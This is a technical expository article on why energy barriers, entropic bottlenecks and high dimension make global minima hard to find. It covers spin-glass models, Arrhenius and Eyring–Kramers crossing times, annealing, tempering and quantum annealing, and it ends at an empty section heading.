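# Energy Barriers and the Difficulty of Finding a Global Minimum in High Dimensions

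## Local minima, barriers and the spin-glass models used to study them

Global optimisation is the problem of finding the point where a function is lowest. It arises when many choices interact, as with the orientations of the atomic magnets in an alloy, the division of a network into two groups with few links between them, or the weights of a neural network. The usual method, local search, starts at some point and keeps moving to a lower neighbouring point until there is none. It stops at a local minimum, which may not be the lowest one. To reach a lower minimum in small steps, the search must first go uphill, and the least height it has to climb is called an energy barrier.

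The vocabulary comes from physics, where the function is an energy and the small steps are thermal motion. Physicists who studied glasses and disordered magnets found models in which the number of local minima grows exponentially with the number of variables. Ros (2025), in *High-dimensional random landscapes*, calls such landscapes rugged. Computer scientists and statisticians have since adopted these models to test what optimisation algorithms can do.

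### Critical points and barrier heights

The function to minimise is called the objective, or energy. It assigns a number to every configuration of N variables, and the configuration with the lowest energy is the ground state. When the variables are continuous, the gradient and the Hessian describe the energy near a point. The gradient is the vector of the N first derivatives and points in the direction of steepest ascent. The Hessian is the N-by-N matrix of second derivatives, and its eigenvalues measure the curvature along N mutually perpendicular directions.

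A critical point is a point where the gradient is zero. If all the Hessian's eigenvalues there are positive, the energy rises in every direction and the point is a local minimum. If only some are negative, the point is a saddle, and if all are negative, it is a local maximum. The number of negative eigenvalues is the point's index. The basin of a local minimum is the set of starting points from which steepest descent ends at that minimum.

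A function of two variables is enough to show all of this:

f(x, y) = 3x⁴ + 4x³ − 12x² + y²

The energy function f(x, y) = 3x⁴ + 4x³ − 12x² + y² has a gradient with components 12x(x − 1)(x + 2) and 2y, so its critical points are (−2, 0), (0, 0) and (1, 0), with energies −32, 0 and −5. The second derivative in y is always 2, while the second derivative in x is 72, −24 and 36 at the three points. The first and last points are therefore local minima, and (0, 0) is a saddle of index 1 between them. Descent from any point with x > 0 ends at (1, 0) rather than at the ground state, (−2, 0).

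The energy barrier between (1, 0) and (−2, 0) is determined by the continuous path between them whose highest point is lowest. The straight path along the x-axis peaks at the saddle, at energy 0, while a detour through (0, 1) reaches at least 1. No path can peak below 0, because every path must cross the line x = 0, where the energy is y², which is never negative. The barrier height is the climb from the starting minimum to this lowest possible peak, which is 5 from the shallow well and 32 from the deep one.

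Berglund (2011), in *Kramers' law*, calls this lowest possible peak the communication height and notes that in general the optimal path reaches it at a single saddle of index 1. If the saddle had two downhill directions, a path could use the second to go around the saddle point at a lower height, so the saddle would not be the lowest crossing.

The climb out of a minimum also depends on the destination. *Interface dynamics of a metastable mass-conserving spatially extended diffusion* (2015) defines the communication height as the smallest climb needed to get from the starting minimum to a given set of points. The destination matters for global search because the easiest exit from a minimum may lead to another minimum that is no better, and the climb to a lower one can be much larger. "Barrier height" on its own means the climb to the easiest exit.

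The same definitions apply when the variables can only be +1 or −1, although there is no gradient. In *Universal activated aging and weak ergodicity breaking in spin and structural glasses* (2025), a local minimum is a configuration with lower energy than all N configurations that differ from it in one variable. A path is a sequence of single flips. Each path between two minima has a highest energy, and the saddle is again the point where this highest energy is lowest over all paths.

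A simple example has N variables σᵢ = ±1, with N even, that all prefer to agree, and energy −(1/2N)(σ₁ + … + σ_N)². The two minima are "all +1" and "all −1", each with energy −N/2. Flipping one variable changes the sum by 2, so any path of single flips between the minima must pass through a configuration whose sum and energy are both 0. The barrier is therefore N/2, or 50 for a hundred variables. A barrier like this, whose height grows in proportion to N, is called extensive. It can trap a noisy local search for a very long time, because the mean crossing time grows roughly exponentially with the barrier's height divided by the temperature. But a high barrier does not by itself make the ground state hard to find. In this model both minima are ground states, and they can be written down immediately.

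### Exponential cost without a barrier

Global search can take exponential time even in a landscape with no barriers. *A Distributional View of High Dimensional Optimization* (Benning, 2025) gives the standard argument. Suppose that an algorithm can ask for the value of f at any point of the d-dimensional unit cube, and otherwise knows only that f is Lipschitz with constant L, meaning that its value changes by at most L times the distance moved. Distance here is the largest difference in any one coordinate. The aim is to find a point where f is within ε of its minimum.

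Grid search divides the cube into small cubes of side 2ε/L and evaluates f at each centre. Every point lies within ε/L of some centre, so the lowest value found is within ε of the minimum. With L = 1 and ε = 0.1, there are 5 small cubes along each axis, so the search takes 5^d evaluations. That is 25 in two dimensions, almost ten million in ten, and about 8 × 10⁶⁹ in a hundred.

No algorithm can do appreciably better. Suppose that an algorithm stops after fewer than 5^d − 1 evaluations, all of which returned zero, and returns a point as its answer. Cubes of side 0.2 centered on the evaluated points and the answer are too few to cover the whole domain, so some point z lies farther than 0.1 from all of these points. A function can be zero everywhere except in a funnel around z, with sides of slope 1, that is just wide enough to reach the nearest of them. This function is zero at every evaluated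 point and at the answer but below −0.1 at z, so the algorithm's error is larger than allowed.

Gradients do not help, because the gradient is also zero at every evaluated point. Smoothness helps only a little. If the gradient is itself Lipschitz, the funnel must have a rounded tip and rim and be wider for a given depth. This reduces the number of evaluations needed from the order of (L/ε)^d to (L/ε)^(d/2), which is still exponential in d.

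*Every Call is Precious* (2025) gives the same limit for a fixed number of evaluations, using a bound that Bull proved in 2011. After n evaluations, the error that the best algorithm can guarantee shrinks only as n^(−1/d), so halving it takes 2^d times as many evaluations, or about 10³⁰ times as many in a hundred dimensions. The bound is on the expected error, so it also applies to algorithms that choose evaluation points at random.

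The floor in this construction is flat, and a path from anywhere on it to the bottom of the funnel never has to climb. The minimum is hard to find only because the dimension is high. A small hole occupies a share of the volume that shrinks exponentially with dimension, and nothing outside the hole indicates where it is.

*Every Call is Precious* describes such functions, which are almost constant except for spikes, as having limited practical relevance, and Benning regards them as adversarial. The classical remedy is to assume properties of the function that supply the missing information. The Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality, for example, requires the squared length of the gradient to be at least a fixed multiple of the difference in energy from the global minimum. Gradient descent on a smooth function then converges exponentially fast. But the inequality also makes every critical point a global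 minimum, which rules out the landscapes where barriers matter. Benning's alternative is to study functions drawn at random, an approach that physicists had reached by another route.

### Two random energies

Spin glasses began as models of alloys in which the magnetic atoms sit at random positions. Each atom has a magnetic moment, its spin, which in the simplest description is either +1 or −1. Some pairs of spins have lower energy when they are equal and others when they are opposite, in no regular pattern, so these conditions conflict. For example, if spins 1 and 2 have lower energy when equal, and so do 2 and 3, but 1 and 3 have lower energy when opposite, no assignment satisfies all three pairs.

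The Sherrington–Kirkpatrick (SK) model, which David Sherrington and Scott Kirkpatrick proposed in 1975, couples every spin to every other. Its energy is

H(σ) = −(1/√N) Σ gᵢⱼ σᵢ σⱼ, summed over all pairs i < j,

where each σᵢ is +1 or −1 and the gᵢⱼ are independent Gaussian random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. One draw of all the gᵢⱼ is an instance. Some authors maximise instead of minimising, which changes nothing, since flipping the sign of every gᵢⱼ gives an equally likely instance.

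The spherical p-spin model replaces pairs by groups of p and lets the spins take any real values whose squares sum to N, so that the configurations form a sphere of radius √N. For p = 3 the energy is

H(σ) = (1/N) Σ Gᵢⱼₖ σᵢ σⱼ σₖ, summed over all i, j and k,

again with independent standard Gaussian coefficients. For general p the sum runs over all products of p spins, and the prefactor is N^(−(p−1)/2). Pacco (2025), in *Exploring high-dimensional random landscapes*, treats this model as the simplest high-dimensional random landscape. It is also the one in which mathematicians have proved the most about barriers.

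With these prefactors, the p-spin energy of any fixed configuration is a Gaussian random variable with variance N, so it is typically of order √N, which is negligible per spin. The ground-state energy is the lowest of exponentially many such values and is of order N. For the SK model the variance is about N/2. If the 2^N energies were independent, the lowest would be near −√(log 2) ≈ −0.833 per spin. The energies are correlated, so the true minimum is higher. Montanari (2026), in *Spin Glass Concepts in Computer Science, Statistics, and Learning*, quotes a numerical evaluation of −0.763168 per spin in the limit of large N.

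Numerical values depend on the convention used to define the energy. For instance, *Exponentially Slow Mixing of the Low Temperature SK Model* (Sellke, 2025) sums over ordered pairs with independent coefficients, which makes the energies larger by a factor of √2.

What distinguishes one random landscape from another is how strongly the energies of different configurations depend on each other, and this depends on their overlap:

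q(σ, σ′) = (1/N)(σ₁σ′₁ + … + σ_Nσ′_N)

The overlap of two configurations is 1 when they coincide and close to 0 when they are unrelated. For ±1 spins it is the fraction of spins that agree minus the fraction that disagree, so two configurations that agree on three quarters of their spins have overlap 0.5. In the spherical p-spin model, the energies of two configurations with overlap q have covariance N times q^p, and their correlation is q^p. At overlap 0.9 the correlation is 0.73 for p = 3 but only 0.12 for p = 20. As p increases, the energies of nearby configurations become less correlated and the landscape becomes rougher.

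By contrast, the energy of the spherical model with p = 2 is a quadratic form whose critical points are the eigenvectors of a random matrix. All of them are saddles or maxima except the ground state and its mirror image, and Ros uses this model as the example of a landscape that is not rugged. The SK energy is also quadratic, but restricting the spins to ±1 makes its landscape rugged.

Polynomials with Gaussian coefficients are worth studying because their typical behaviour can be calculated, even though nobody expects a real objective to have this form. When N is large, the minimum energy per spin barely varies from one instance to the next, and Parisi's formula, which Talagrand proved in 2006, gives its limit for the SK model. Montanari recounts a theorem showing that the same constant, after rescaling, also determines the minimum number of links that must be cut to split a random network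 into equal halves when the average number of links per node is large. A random function also has an informative gradient almost everywhere, unlike the flat floor with its funnel. If local search still fails on it, the reason cannot be that someone chose the function to defeat the search.

A second difference from the black-box setting is that an algorithm can read the whole SK instance, which is a list of N(N − 1)/2 numbers. These numbers determine the ground state, and for small N the algorithm can find it by trying all 2^N configurations. For larger N the search may take too long, but any claim about running time depends on the algorithm and the instances considered.

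### Three meanings of "hard"

Writers who call a minimisation problem "hard" can mean at least three different things, and the evidence is stronger for some of these than for others.

**A particular dynamics is slow.** This claim concerns one way of moving through the landscape, such as gradient descent with added noise, or Glauber dynamics, which repeatedly picks a spin and resets it at random with a bias towards lower energy. Ros uses "hard" in this sense, to describe optimisation that takes local dynamics a time exponential in N. The evidence for such a claim includes crossing times, barrier heights, and the barriers that experimenters measure along paths between trained neural networks. For the SK model, Sellke proved that at low enough temperature the mixing time of Glauber dynamics, the time it needs to get close to equilibrium from the worst starting point, is at least exponential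 in N. His proof uses rare configurations in which flipping almost any single spin raises the energy by a definite amount, and he thinks it plausible that the dynamics escapes faster from a random start.

**No known fast algorithm solves typical random instances.** Slow dynamics alone does not show that a problem is hard for every algorithm, because an algorithm need not move by small steps or follow the landscape. In the SK model, for example, whether fast algorithms can get close to the ground state depends on the overlaps between configurations of nearly minimal energy. If some intermediate range of overlaps never occurs, the model has an overlap gap, and large families of algorithms fail. Lopatto (2026), in *Full replica symmetry breaking in the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model*, settled the structure of the overlaps at every temperature below the critical one. Chen (2026), in *FRSB in the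 SK spin glass*, extended the result to zero temperature, with proofs that ChatGPT 5.6 produced and Chen checked. It follows that pairs of near-optimal configurations exist at every overlap between 0 and 1, so the SK model has no overlap gap.

An existing message-passing algorithm needed this condition to come within any fixed fraction of the optimum. Herman, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2026), in *A Fully Polynomial Approximation Algorithm for the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick Model*, have since reduced the number of operations to order N²/ε for a relative error of ε, once N is large enough for that ε. This count excludes the computation of Parisi's functions, which do not depend on the instance. So Glauber dynamics fails on this model from its worst start, but a different method can solve it approximately. These guarantees stop at a fraction 1 − ε of the optimum, so they do not extend to finding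 the exact ground state.

For other random energies, including the spherical p-spin model with p of 3 or more, the evidence points the other way. Montanari describes a theorem showing that a broad class of algorithms cannot get below a certain energy, which in these models lies above the ground state. The class consists of algorithms whose output is stable, in a precise sense, when the instance changes. An algorithm outside it could in principle do better.

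**No fast algorithm can minimise every quadratic energy over ±1 variables unless P equals NP.** The instances may be arbitrary, even chosen by an opponent. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in time polynomial in the input size, and NP is the class whose "yes" answers an algorithm can check that fast. Most computer scientists believe that the two differ, but nobody has proved it. The minimisation problem includes max-cut, which is NP-complete. Montanari also cites a 2005 theorem of Arora and colleagues that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee more than a fraction 1/(log N)^c of the optimum on every matrix, for some constant c > 0.

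The bound for Lipschitz functions is also a worst-case result, but it counts function evaluations instead of computing steps and does not depend on an unproved hypothesis. Neither result conflicts with the fast SK algorithms. An SK instance is also a matrix, and those algorithms reach any fixed fraction of the optimum on almost every large Gaussian matrix. The matrices that make the worst case hard must therefore be very different from typical Gaussian ones.

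## How long it takes to cross a barrier

The standard model of a noisy local search is the Langevin equation. It describes a point that slides downhill in the energy f while random kicks push it in all directions:

dx = −∇f(x) dt + √(2T) dW

W is Brownian motion in N dimensions, and the temperature T sets the strength of the kicks. At T = 0 only the first term remains, which is gradient descent in continuous time. At any positive temperature, if f grows fast enough far away, the point gradually forgets where it started. The probability density for finding it at x then settles to the equilibrium, or Gibbs, distribution

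π(x) = e^(−βf(x)) / Z,

where β = 1/T is the inverse temperature and Z is the constant that makes the total probability 1. As T falls towards zero, π concentrates on the ground state, so a point that had reached equilibrium at a very low temperature would have solved the minimisation problem. The cost of the method is the time it takes to reach equilibrium.

### The Arrhenius law in one dimension

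The energy f(x) = 3x⁴ + 4x³ − 12x², which is the earlier two-variable example without its y² term, has a shallow well at x = 1 and a deep one at x = −2. The top of the barrier between them is at x = 0. Let w(x) be the mean time that a point starting at x needs to reach a target a near the bottom of the deep well. In a short time dt the point drifts by −f′(x) dt and receives a kick of variance 2T dt. So w(x) must equal dt plus the average of w over the places where the point lands. Expanding that average gives

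T w″(x) − f′(x) w′(x) = −1.

Multiplying by e^(−f/T) turns the left side into the derivative of T e^(−f/T) w′. Two integrations then give a formula that Berglund uses to derive the crossing time:

w(x) = (1/T) ∫ₐˣ e^(f(z)/T) [ ∫_z^∞ e^(−f(y)/T) dy ] dz

When T is small, almost all of the outer integral comes from the neighbourhood of the barrier top s, and almost all of the inner one from the neighbourhood of the starting minimum m. Near each of these points f is close to a parabola, so both integrals become Gaussian. Their values are √(2πT/|f″(s)|) e^(f(s)/T) and √(2πT/f″(m)) e^(−f(m)/T). The factors of T cancel, leaving

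w ≈ 2π / √(f″(m) |f″(s)|) × e^((f(s) − f(m))/T).

The exponential factor is the Arrhenius law, which van 't Hoff proposed for chemical reactions and Arrhenius later justified physically. In the example, the barrier is 5 above the shallow well, the curvatures are 36 and −24, and the factor in front of the exponential is about 0.21, so the mean crossing time is about 32 at T = 1, 4,700 at T = 0.5 and 10⁸ at T = 0.25. The barrier is 32 above the deep well, and the return crossing takes about 10¹³ at T = 1.

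Why does the exponent contain only the height of the barrier? At low temperature, the probability that the kicks carry the point along a given path φ is about e^(−C/T), where the cost C is ¼∫|φ′ + ∇f(φ)|² dt. Descent costs nothing, because there φ′ = −∇f. For any other path, expanding the square shows that

C = ¼∫|φ′ − ∇f(φ)|² dt + f(end) − f(start).

The integral is zero when the path is a descent run backwards, so the minimum action needed to climb to the saddle is exactly the barrier height, however long or winding the route is. Each stretch of time acts as one attempt to cross, with success probability p of about e^(−height/T), and the mean number of attempts is 1/p. The waiting time is nearly exponentially distributed, so the expected remaining wait is nearly the same however long the point has already waited.

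### The Eyring–Kramers formula in many dimensions

With N variables, let m be the starting minimum, s the saddle of index 1 through which the lowest path passes, and H the Hessian. The Eyring–Kramers formula for the mean crossing time is

time ≈ (2π / |λ₁(s)|) × √( |det H(s)| / det H(m) ) × e^((f(s) − f(m))/T),

where λ₁(s) is the single negative eigenvalue at the saddle. A determinant is the product of the eigenvalues, so each direction contributes its curvature to the formula. The last factor is the Arrhenius law again, with the barrier height in the exponent.

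Small curvatures at the minimum make the well wide, so the point spends most of its time far from the exit and takes longer to cross. At the saddle, small values of the N − 1 positive curvatures make the pass wide, which shortens the crossing time. If the negative curvature λ₁(s) is close to zero, the barrier is flat at the top, and the crossing takes longer because the point stays near the top for a while and often slips back.

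Adding the y² term back to the example doesn't change the crossing time, because the curvature in y is 2 at both the minimum and the saddle and cancels. If the curvature in y at the saddle were 0.02, the crossing would be ten times faster.

A complete proof of the formula appeared only in 2004, and it applies to a fixed function as T goes to zero. With many variables, unlike in one dimension, the factor in front of the exponential can itself be exponential in N. For example, if all the curvatures across the pass are 10% smaller at the saddle than at the minimum, together they multiply the crossing time by about 0.9^(N/2), or e^(−0.053N). Tang and Zhou (2021), in *Simulated annealing from continuum to discretization*, warn that the Gaussian approximation behind such formulas may fail when the dimension and the inverse temperature grow together. In spin glasses the number of available saddles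 can also be exponential in N, so Badiei Khuzani (2026), in *Spectral gap bounds for Langevin dynamics in mixed spherical spin glasses*, sums the formula over all of them.

### A barrier of 0.01 per variable

Now suppose that the barrier height is 0.01N and that the factor in front stays moderate. At inverse temperature β the exponent is 0.01βN.

| Number of variables N | Barrier height | Slowdown at β = 5 | Slowdown at β = 0.5 |
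|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | e^5 ≈ 150 | e^0.5 ≈ 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 10 | e^50 ≈ 5 × 10²¹ | e^5 ≈ 150 |
| 10,000 | 100 | e^500 ≈ 10²¹⁷ | e^50 ≈ 5 × 10²¹ |

If each attempt took a nanosecond, the search at β = 5 would take about 150 nanoseconds to cross the barrier with 100 variables and about 160,000 years with 1,000. With 10,000 variables, it would in practice never cross. At the same β, a computer a million (about e^14) times faster could handle only about 280 more variables in the same time.

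A barrier of 0.01 per variable keeps the point in its well at β = 5, even though the point's average thermal energy is ten times larger. In a parabolic well, each variable has an average energy of T/2 above the minimum, which is 0.1 at this temperature. This energy is spread over N directions, and only the part along the escape route helps the point cross. Crossing requires an energy of 0.01N in that one direction, which has a probability of about e^(−0.05N).

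### The bottleneck argument

The Eyring–Kramers formula requires detailed knowledge of the minimum and the saddle. A cruder argument needs only probabilities, and it covers discrete variables too. It bounds the spectral gap γ, the slowest rate at which the dynamics approaches equilibrium: differences from equilibrium decay at least as fast as e^(−γt), and some decay no faster. The relaxation time is 1/γ. For the Langevin equation the gap is the smallest value, over all functions g that are not constant, of

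T × (equilibrium average of |∇g|²) / (variance of g).

Because γ is a minimum, every g gives an upper bound on it. Suppose that a region B of width w separates two regions A and C. Choose g equal to 0 on A and 1 on C, with a steady rise across B. Its gradient is zero outside B and 1/w inside, so the numerator is at most Tπ(B)/w². Two independent draws from π land on opposite sides with probability at least 2π(A)π(C), which makes the variance at least π(A)π(C). Hence

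γ ≤ T π(B) / (w² π(A) π(C)).

If A and C each hold a fixed share of the probability and B holds e^(−cN), the relaxation time is at least of order e^(cN), apart from the factor w²/T.

For chains that jump, the numerator becomes the probability flow between the two sides. *Slow mixing of Gibbs sampling for the quantum Curie-Weiss model* (2026) uses this flow to derive a lower bound on the escape time. If the chain starts in equilibrium inside A, the probability that it leaves A in any given step is at most the flow divided by π(A). The probability of being outside after t steps is therefore at most t times that ratio, so escape takes at least about π(A) divided by the flow, measured in steps.

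The argument applies to the magnet whose N spins all prefer to agree. Its bottleneck is the set of balanced configurations, whose spins sum to zero and whose energy is N/2 above that of the two minima. At β = 2, each balanced configuration has a weight smaller than that of "all +1" by a factor of e^N, but there are about 2^N of them. Typical equilibrium states have about 98% of their spins pointing the same way. When the number of configurations of each kind is included, the balanced states are less likely than the typical ones by a factor of about e^(0.33N). For N = 100 this factor is about 10¹⁴, while the energy barrier alone would suggest 10⁴³. Below β = 1 the balanced states become the most likely ones and the bottleneck disappears, though the energy barrier is still N/2.

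Crossing times therefore depend on free energy. The free energy of a set of configurations is −T times the logarithm of their total weight, so it is lower when the set has more configurations or when their energies are lower. Gillman and Randall (2026), in *Slow Convergence of Ising and Spin Glass Models with Well-Separated Frustrated Vertices*, needed both effects to prove that local chains take exponential time on a class of lattice spin glasses.

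In a spin glass, it is hard to guess which regions to use as A and C. Ben Arous and Jagannath (2017), in *Spectral gap estimates in mean field spin glasses*, avoid the problem by running two independent copies of the system and tracking their overlap. If two values of the overlap are likely and some value between them is exponentially unlikely, the overlap has a bottleneck and the spectral gap is exponentially small.

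Like the mixing time, the spectral gap describes convergence from the worst starting state. *Sequential Dynamics in Ising Spin Glasses* (2025) calls mixing from random starts more relevant to physics but still poorly understood.

### Exits that are rare instead of high

A bottleneck can arise without any rise in energy, in which case it is called an entropic barrier. For example, two N-dimensional cubes of side 1 could share a wall with a square hole of side ½, with zero energy everywhere inside. The hole takes up a share 2^(−(N−1)) of the wall, or about 10⁻³⁰ for N = 100, so a wandering point needs a time of order 2^N to find it. Heating makes the point move faster but doesn't change the factor 2^N.

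Bellitti, Ricci-Tersenghi and Scardicchio (2021), in *Entropic barriers as a reason for hardness*, found this kind of obstacle in a standard test problem, random 3-XORSAT. The problem has N binary variables and a list of parity checks, each specifying whether the sum of three variables must be even or odd. In their version, every variable belongs to three checks, and the energy is the number of violated checks.

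When each variable belongs to three checks, flipping one that is in k violated checks changes the energy by 3 − 2k. "Entropic barriers as a reason for hardness in both classical and quantum algorithms" tests an algorithm that picks variables at random, with weights that depend on k, and never flips one with k = 0. No flip raises the energy by more than 1, so the algorithm cannot jump over large barriers. It still found solutions about as efficiently as the best algorithms built for landscapes with large barriers. All of these algorithms needed exponential time, as did quantum annealing. The paper attributes the difficulty mainly to entropic barriers.

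Gaussian elimination avoids this obstacle because it does not move locally. It treats the parity checks as linear equations and solves them in time of order N³.

### Heating and restarting

The table shows that raising the temperature tenfold has the same effect on crossing as reducing the number of variables tenfold. But it also raises the average energy, which in a parabolic well goes from 0.1 per variable above the minimum at β = 5 to 1 per variable at β = 0.5. At the higher temperature, the point moves freely between wells but is seldom near the bottom of any of them.

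One remedy is to separate the two jobs. Kontoyiannis and Meyn (2026), in *Fast PAC Global Optimization via Restarted Langevin*, run M independent Langevin searches at a fixed temperature, keep the lowest point that any of them visits, and finish with ordinary gradient descent from there. Let E be slightly larger than the dominant barrier. Let η be the margin of the target region, meaning that every point outside the region has energy at least η above the global minimum. For a failure probability δ, with L = log(1/δ), the exploration time is about

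M × e^(LE/(ηM)),

and the final descent adds a term that grows only like log(1/ε), where ε is the accuracy. A single search that cools slowly to the same accuracy takes about e^(LE/ε). For a barrier of 1, a margin of 0.5, an accuracy of 0.01 and 95% confidence, that is e^300 for slow cooling and e^6 for one hot search followed by descent.

The approximation requires M to be much smaller than L, so it does not hold at M = LE/η, where the formula reaches its minimum of about 2.7 LE/η. That minimum therefore does not show that enough restarts can remove the exponential dependence on the barrier. The formula also omits factors that depend on dimension. Restarting replaces the problem of crossing the barrier with that of landing in a small region by chance. At a fixed temperature, the error of the best of M independent samples shrinks like M^(−2/d) in d dimensions, so halving the error in 100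 dimensions takes 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, times as many samples. Kontoyiannis and Meyn avoid this rate by letting the temperature depend on the accuracy, but the constant that replaces it grows rapidly with d.

### Simulated annealing and Hajek's condition

Simulated annealing starts at a high temperature and lowers it gradually. *Cooling Schedules for Optimal Annealing* (Bruce Hajek, 1988) shows how slowly the temperature must fall to be sure of finding a global minimum. The depth of a local minimum is the smallest climb that leads from it to a configuration of lower energy, and D is the largest depth of any local minimum that is not global. With the schedule T(t) = c/log(1 + t), the probability of being at a global minimum tends to 1 exactly when c is at least D.

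A short calculation shows why the schedule is logarithmic. An attempt to escape at time t succeeds with probability of about e^(−D/T(t)), which for this schedule equals (1 + t)^(−D/c). The sum of these probabilities over all t diverges when D/c is at most 1, so the search keeps escaping. When D/c is larger than 1, the sum is finite and the search may stay in the wrong well forever.

For the magnet, D is zero because both wells are global minima, so any cooling schedule works. For a wrong well of depth 0.01N, the schedule reaches β = 5 only after a time of about e^(0.05N). This is the Arrhenius time, so slow cooling does not avoid the barrier.

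Tang and Zhou bounded the failure probability in continuous time. If T(t) = E/log t and E is larger than D, the probability of still being more than δ above the minimum at time t is at most a constant times t^(−r), for any r below both δ/E and ½(1 − D/E). Choosing E = D + 2δ makes the bound fall fastest, with r arbitrarily close to δ/(D + 2δ). For D = 10 and δ = 0.1, that limit is about 0.0098, so halving the bound takes about 2¹⁰², or 5 × 10³⁰, times as long. Their upper bound on the constant is exponential in the dimension.

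In practice, people cool much faster and accept a higher energy. Bellitti and colleagues annealed 3-XORSAT instances with 100,000 variables at four cooling rates, the slowest a thousand times slower than the fastest. The energy settled near 0.018 violated checks per variable, although each instance had a solution that violated no checks.

### Parallel tempering

Parallel tempering keeps copies of the system at a ladder of temperatures. Each copy makes ordinary noisy moves, and from time to time the algorithm proposes to exchange the configurations of two neighbouring copies i and j. It accepts with probability

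min{1, e^((1/Tᵢ − 1/Tⱼ)(f(xᵢ) − f(xⱼ)))}.

If the colder copy has the higher energy, the exchange always happens. Otherwise it happens with a probability chosen to leave every copy's equilibrium distribution unchanged. A configuration stuck at low temperature can thus move to higher temperatures, cross the barrier where crossing is easy, and return to low temperature in another well.

The temperature ladder needs a manageable number of copies. Neighbouring copies exchange configurations only if their energy ranges overlap. In a parabolic well with N variables, the mean energy is NT/2 and the energy fluctuates by T√(N/2), so neighbouring temperatures can differ by a fraction of roughly √(2/N). For 10,000 variables that fraction is 1.4%, and going from T = 0.2 to T = 20, where the slowdown in the example falls to e^5, takes about 330 copies.

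*Rapid convergence of tempering chains to multimodal Gibbs measures* (Son, 2026) proves that tempering removes the exponential dependence on temperature for a broad class of fixed energies with two wells. As the lowest temperature T falls, the spectral gap is at least of order T¹¹, while the gap of plain Langevin dynamics shrinks exponentially in 1/T. The algorithm does not require the wells' locations, but each well must keep a non-negligible share of the probability at every temperature in the ladder.

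This bound is less useful for many variables because its constant contains the factor e^(−2(1 + 1/T₀)U), where T₀ < 1 is the highest temperature and U is the difference between the maximum and minimum energy. Since U is at least the barrier height, a barrier of 0.01N makes this factor smaller than e^(−0.04N). The theorem therefore does not rule out an exponentially long run, but it does not prove that one is necessary either, because it only bounds the gap from below.

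Other results show that tempering can fail. Woodard, Schmidler and Huber (2009), in *Sufficient Conditions for Torpid Mixing of Parallel and Simulated Tempering*, link slow mixing to tall, narrow peaks of the target distribution, which correspond to deep, narrow wells of the energy. Suppose two parabolic wells carry equal weight at temperature T, and one is half as wide in every direction. Its volume is smaller by a factor of 2^N, so its bottom must be lower by NT log 2 to compensate. At temperature 2T the extra depth has only half the effect, and the narrow well holds a share of about 2^(−N/2). For N = 100, a hot copy is in the narrow well about once in 10¹⁵ samples. The narrow well contains the ground state, so the hot copies, which are meant to find new wells, almost never find the global minimum. Woodard and colleagues add that the usual convergence tests can miss the problem, since a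 ladder whose copies are all in the wide well appears to have reached equilibrium.

Tempering can also fail because of a phase transition within its ladder of temperatures. In the magnet with two spin values, the preferred majority grows continuously from zero as the temperature falls, so a configuration can adjust gradually. In the analogous model with three spin values, the Potts model, the ordered state appears suddenly with a large majority. Near the transition temperature, a bottleneck separates ordered from disordered configurations, and no choice of intermediate temperatures removes it.

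### Quantum annealing

Quantum annealing replaces thermal fluctuations with quantum ones. For ±1 variables, the machine starts in the ground state of a strong transverse field, which puts every spin in an equal superposition of both values. It then weakens the field while turning on the energy to be minimised. If the change is slow enough, the system stays in the ground state. During this process, the system can tunnel through a barrier instead of climbing over it.

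The time needed to tunnel through a barrier depends on the barrier's width as well as its height. *Classical and Quantum Speedups for Non-Convex Optimization via Energy Conserving Descent* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares thermal crossing with tunnelling on a one-dimensional energy with minima at −a and a and a barrier of height b. The logarithm of the crossing time is proportional to b for noisy gradient descent, regardless of a, and to a√b for a quantum walk that tunnels. Making the barrier four times higher and half as wide quadruples this logarithm for noisy gradient descent but leaves it unchanged for the quantum walk. Tunnelling is therefore best suited to tall, thin barriers. *Quantum Annealing for Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) lists broad barriers and entropic bottlenecks as the cases in which thermal methods can do better.

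The advantage of tunnelling tends to shrink as the number of variables N grows. If the barrier height grows like N and the distance between the wells grows like √N, as it does for unrelated configurations of N variables of order 1, then the width times the square root of the height also grows like N. Tunnelling then changes only the constant in the exponent, and the time is still exponential in N. The exponent falls to order √N only if the barrier stays thin as it gets taller.

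Many quantum annealing experiments use energy functions designed with tall, thin barriers. *Quantum Annealing* (2026), a review, cautions that a machine can show clear quantum effects in such tests without being faster than the best classical algorithm. The evidence for a quantum advantage is better for finding low energies than for finding the ground state. *Quantum annealing and condensed matter physics* (2026) reports that Munoz-Bauza and Lidar (2025) found a scaling advantage over the best classical methods in approximate optimisation.

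*Reaching states below the threshold energy in spin glasses via quantum annealing* (Baldwin, 2026) studies spherical p-spin models in the limit of infinitely many spins N, for runs whose duration τ does not grow with N. With p = 3, quantum and simulated annealing both approached the threshold energy, where typical critical points change from saddles to minima. Quantum annealing was slower: its excess over that limit fell as τ^(−0.51), compared with τ^(−0.66) for simulated annealing. Adding a p = 14 term allowed both methods to get below the threshold and made quantum annealing the faster one, with an exponent of 0.54 compared with 0.28 for simulated annealing. Halving the excess then required a run 3.6 times as long for quantum annealing and 12 times as long for simulated annealing.

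Baldwin suggests that the high-degree term covers the landscape with narrow pits that trap searches that follow the gradient. He notes that if the quantum method does better only because it does not follow the gradient, a classical method that also conserves energy might do just as well. Neither method crosses the barriers around the deepest wells in these runs, because crossings are exponentially rare and the runs have a fixed length.

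### Energy-conserving descent

Energy-conserving descent is a classical method of this kind. It moves a point at a speed proportional to √V, where V = f − f₀ and f₀ is a guess for the global minimum value. The point therefore speeds up as it climbs and slows down as it descends. If the guess is exact, the point slows to a halt at the global minimum. If the guess is too high, it halts where f = f₀, and if the guess is too low, it never stops. Because the point loses no energy, it does not settle in a local minimum as long as V is positive. Random changes of direction turn it around.

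Sun and colleagues analysed two wells in one dimension and found that if the guess is too low by an amount V₀ smaller than the barrier height b, the mean time to go from one well to the other grows only like log(b/V₀). Noisy gradient descent takes a time exponential in b to make the same crossing. A quantum version is faster still, by a factor of at least order b/log b. These times are for continuous motion, and Sun and colleagues leave for later work the question of how many evaluations of f a computer would need to follow that motion.

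A barrier is also easiest to ignore in one dimension, because a point that keeps moving in a straight line must reach the other well, and scanning the line would find it as well. In N dimensions, the point has to leave in a suitable direction. If the fraction of directions that lead to the other well shrinks exponentially with N, a search that crosses the energy barrier quickly still faces an entropic barrier.

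## Counting minima and saddles by energy

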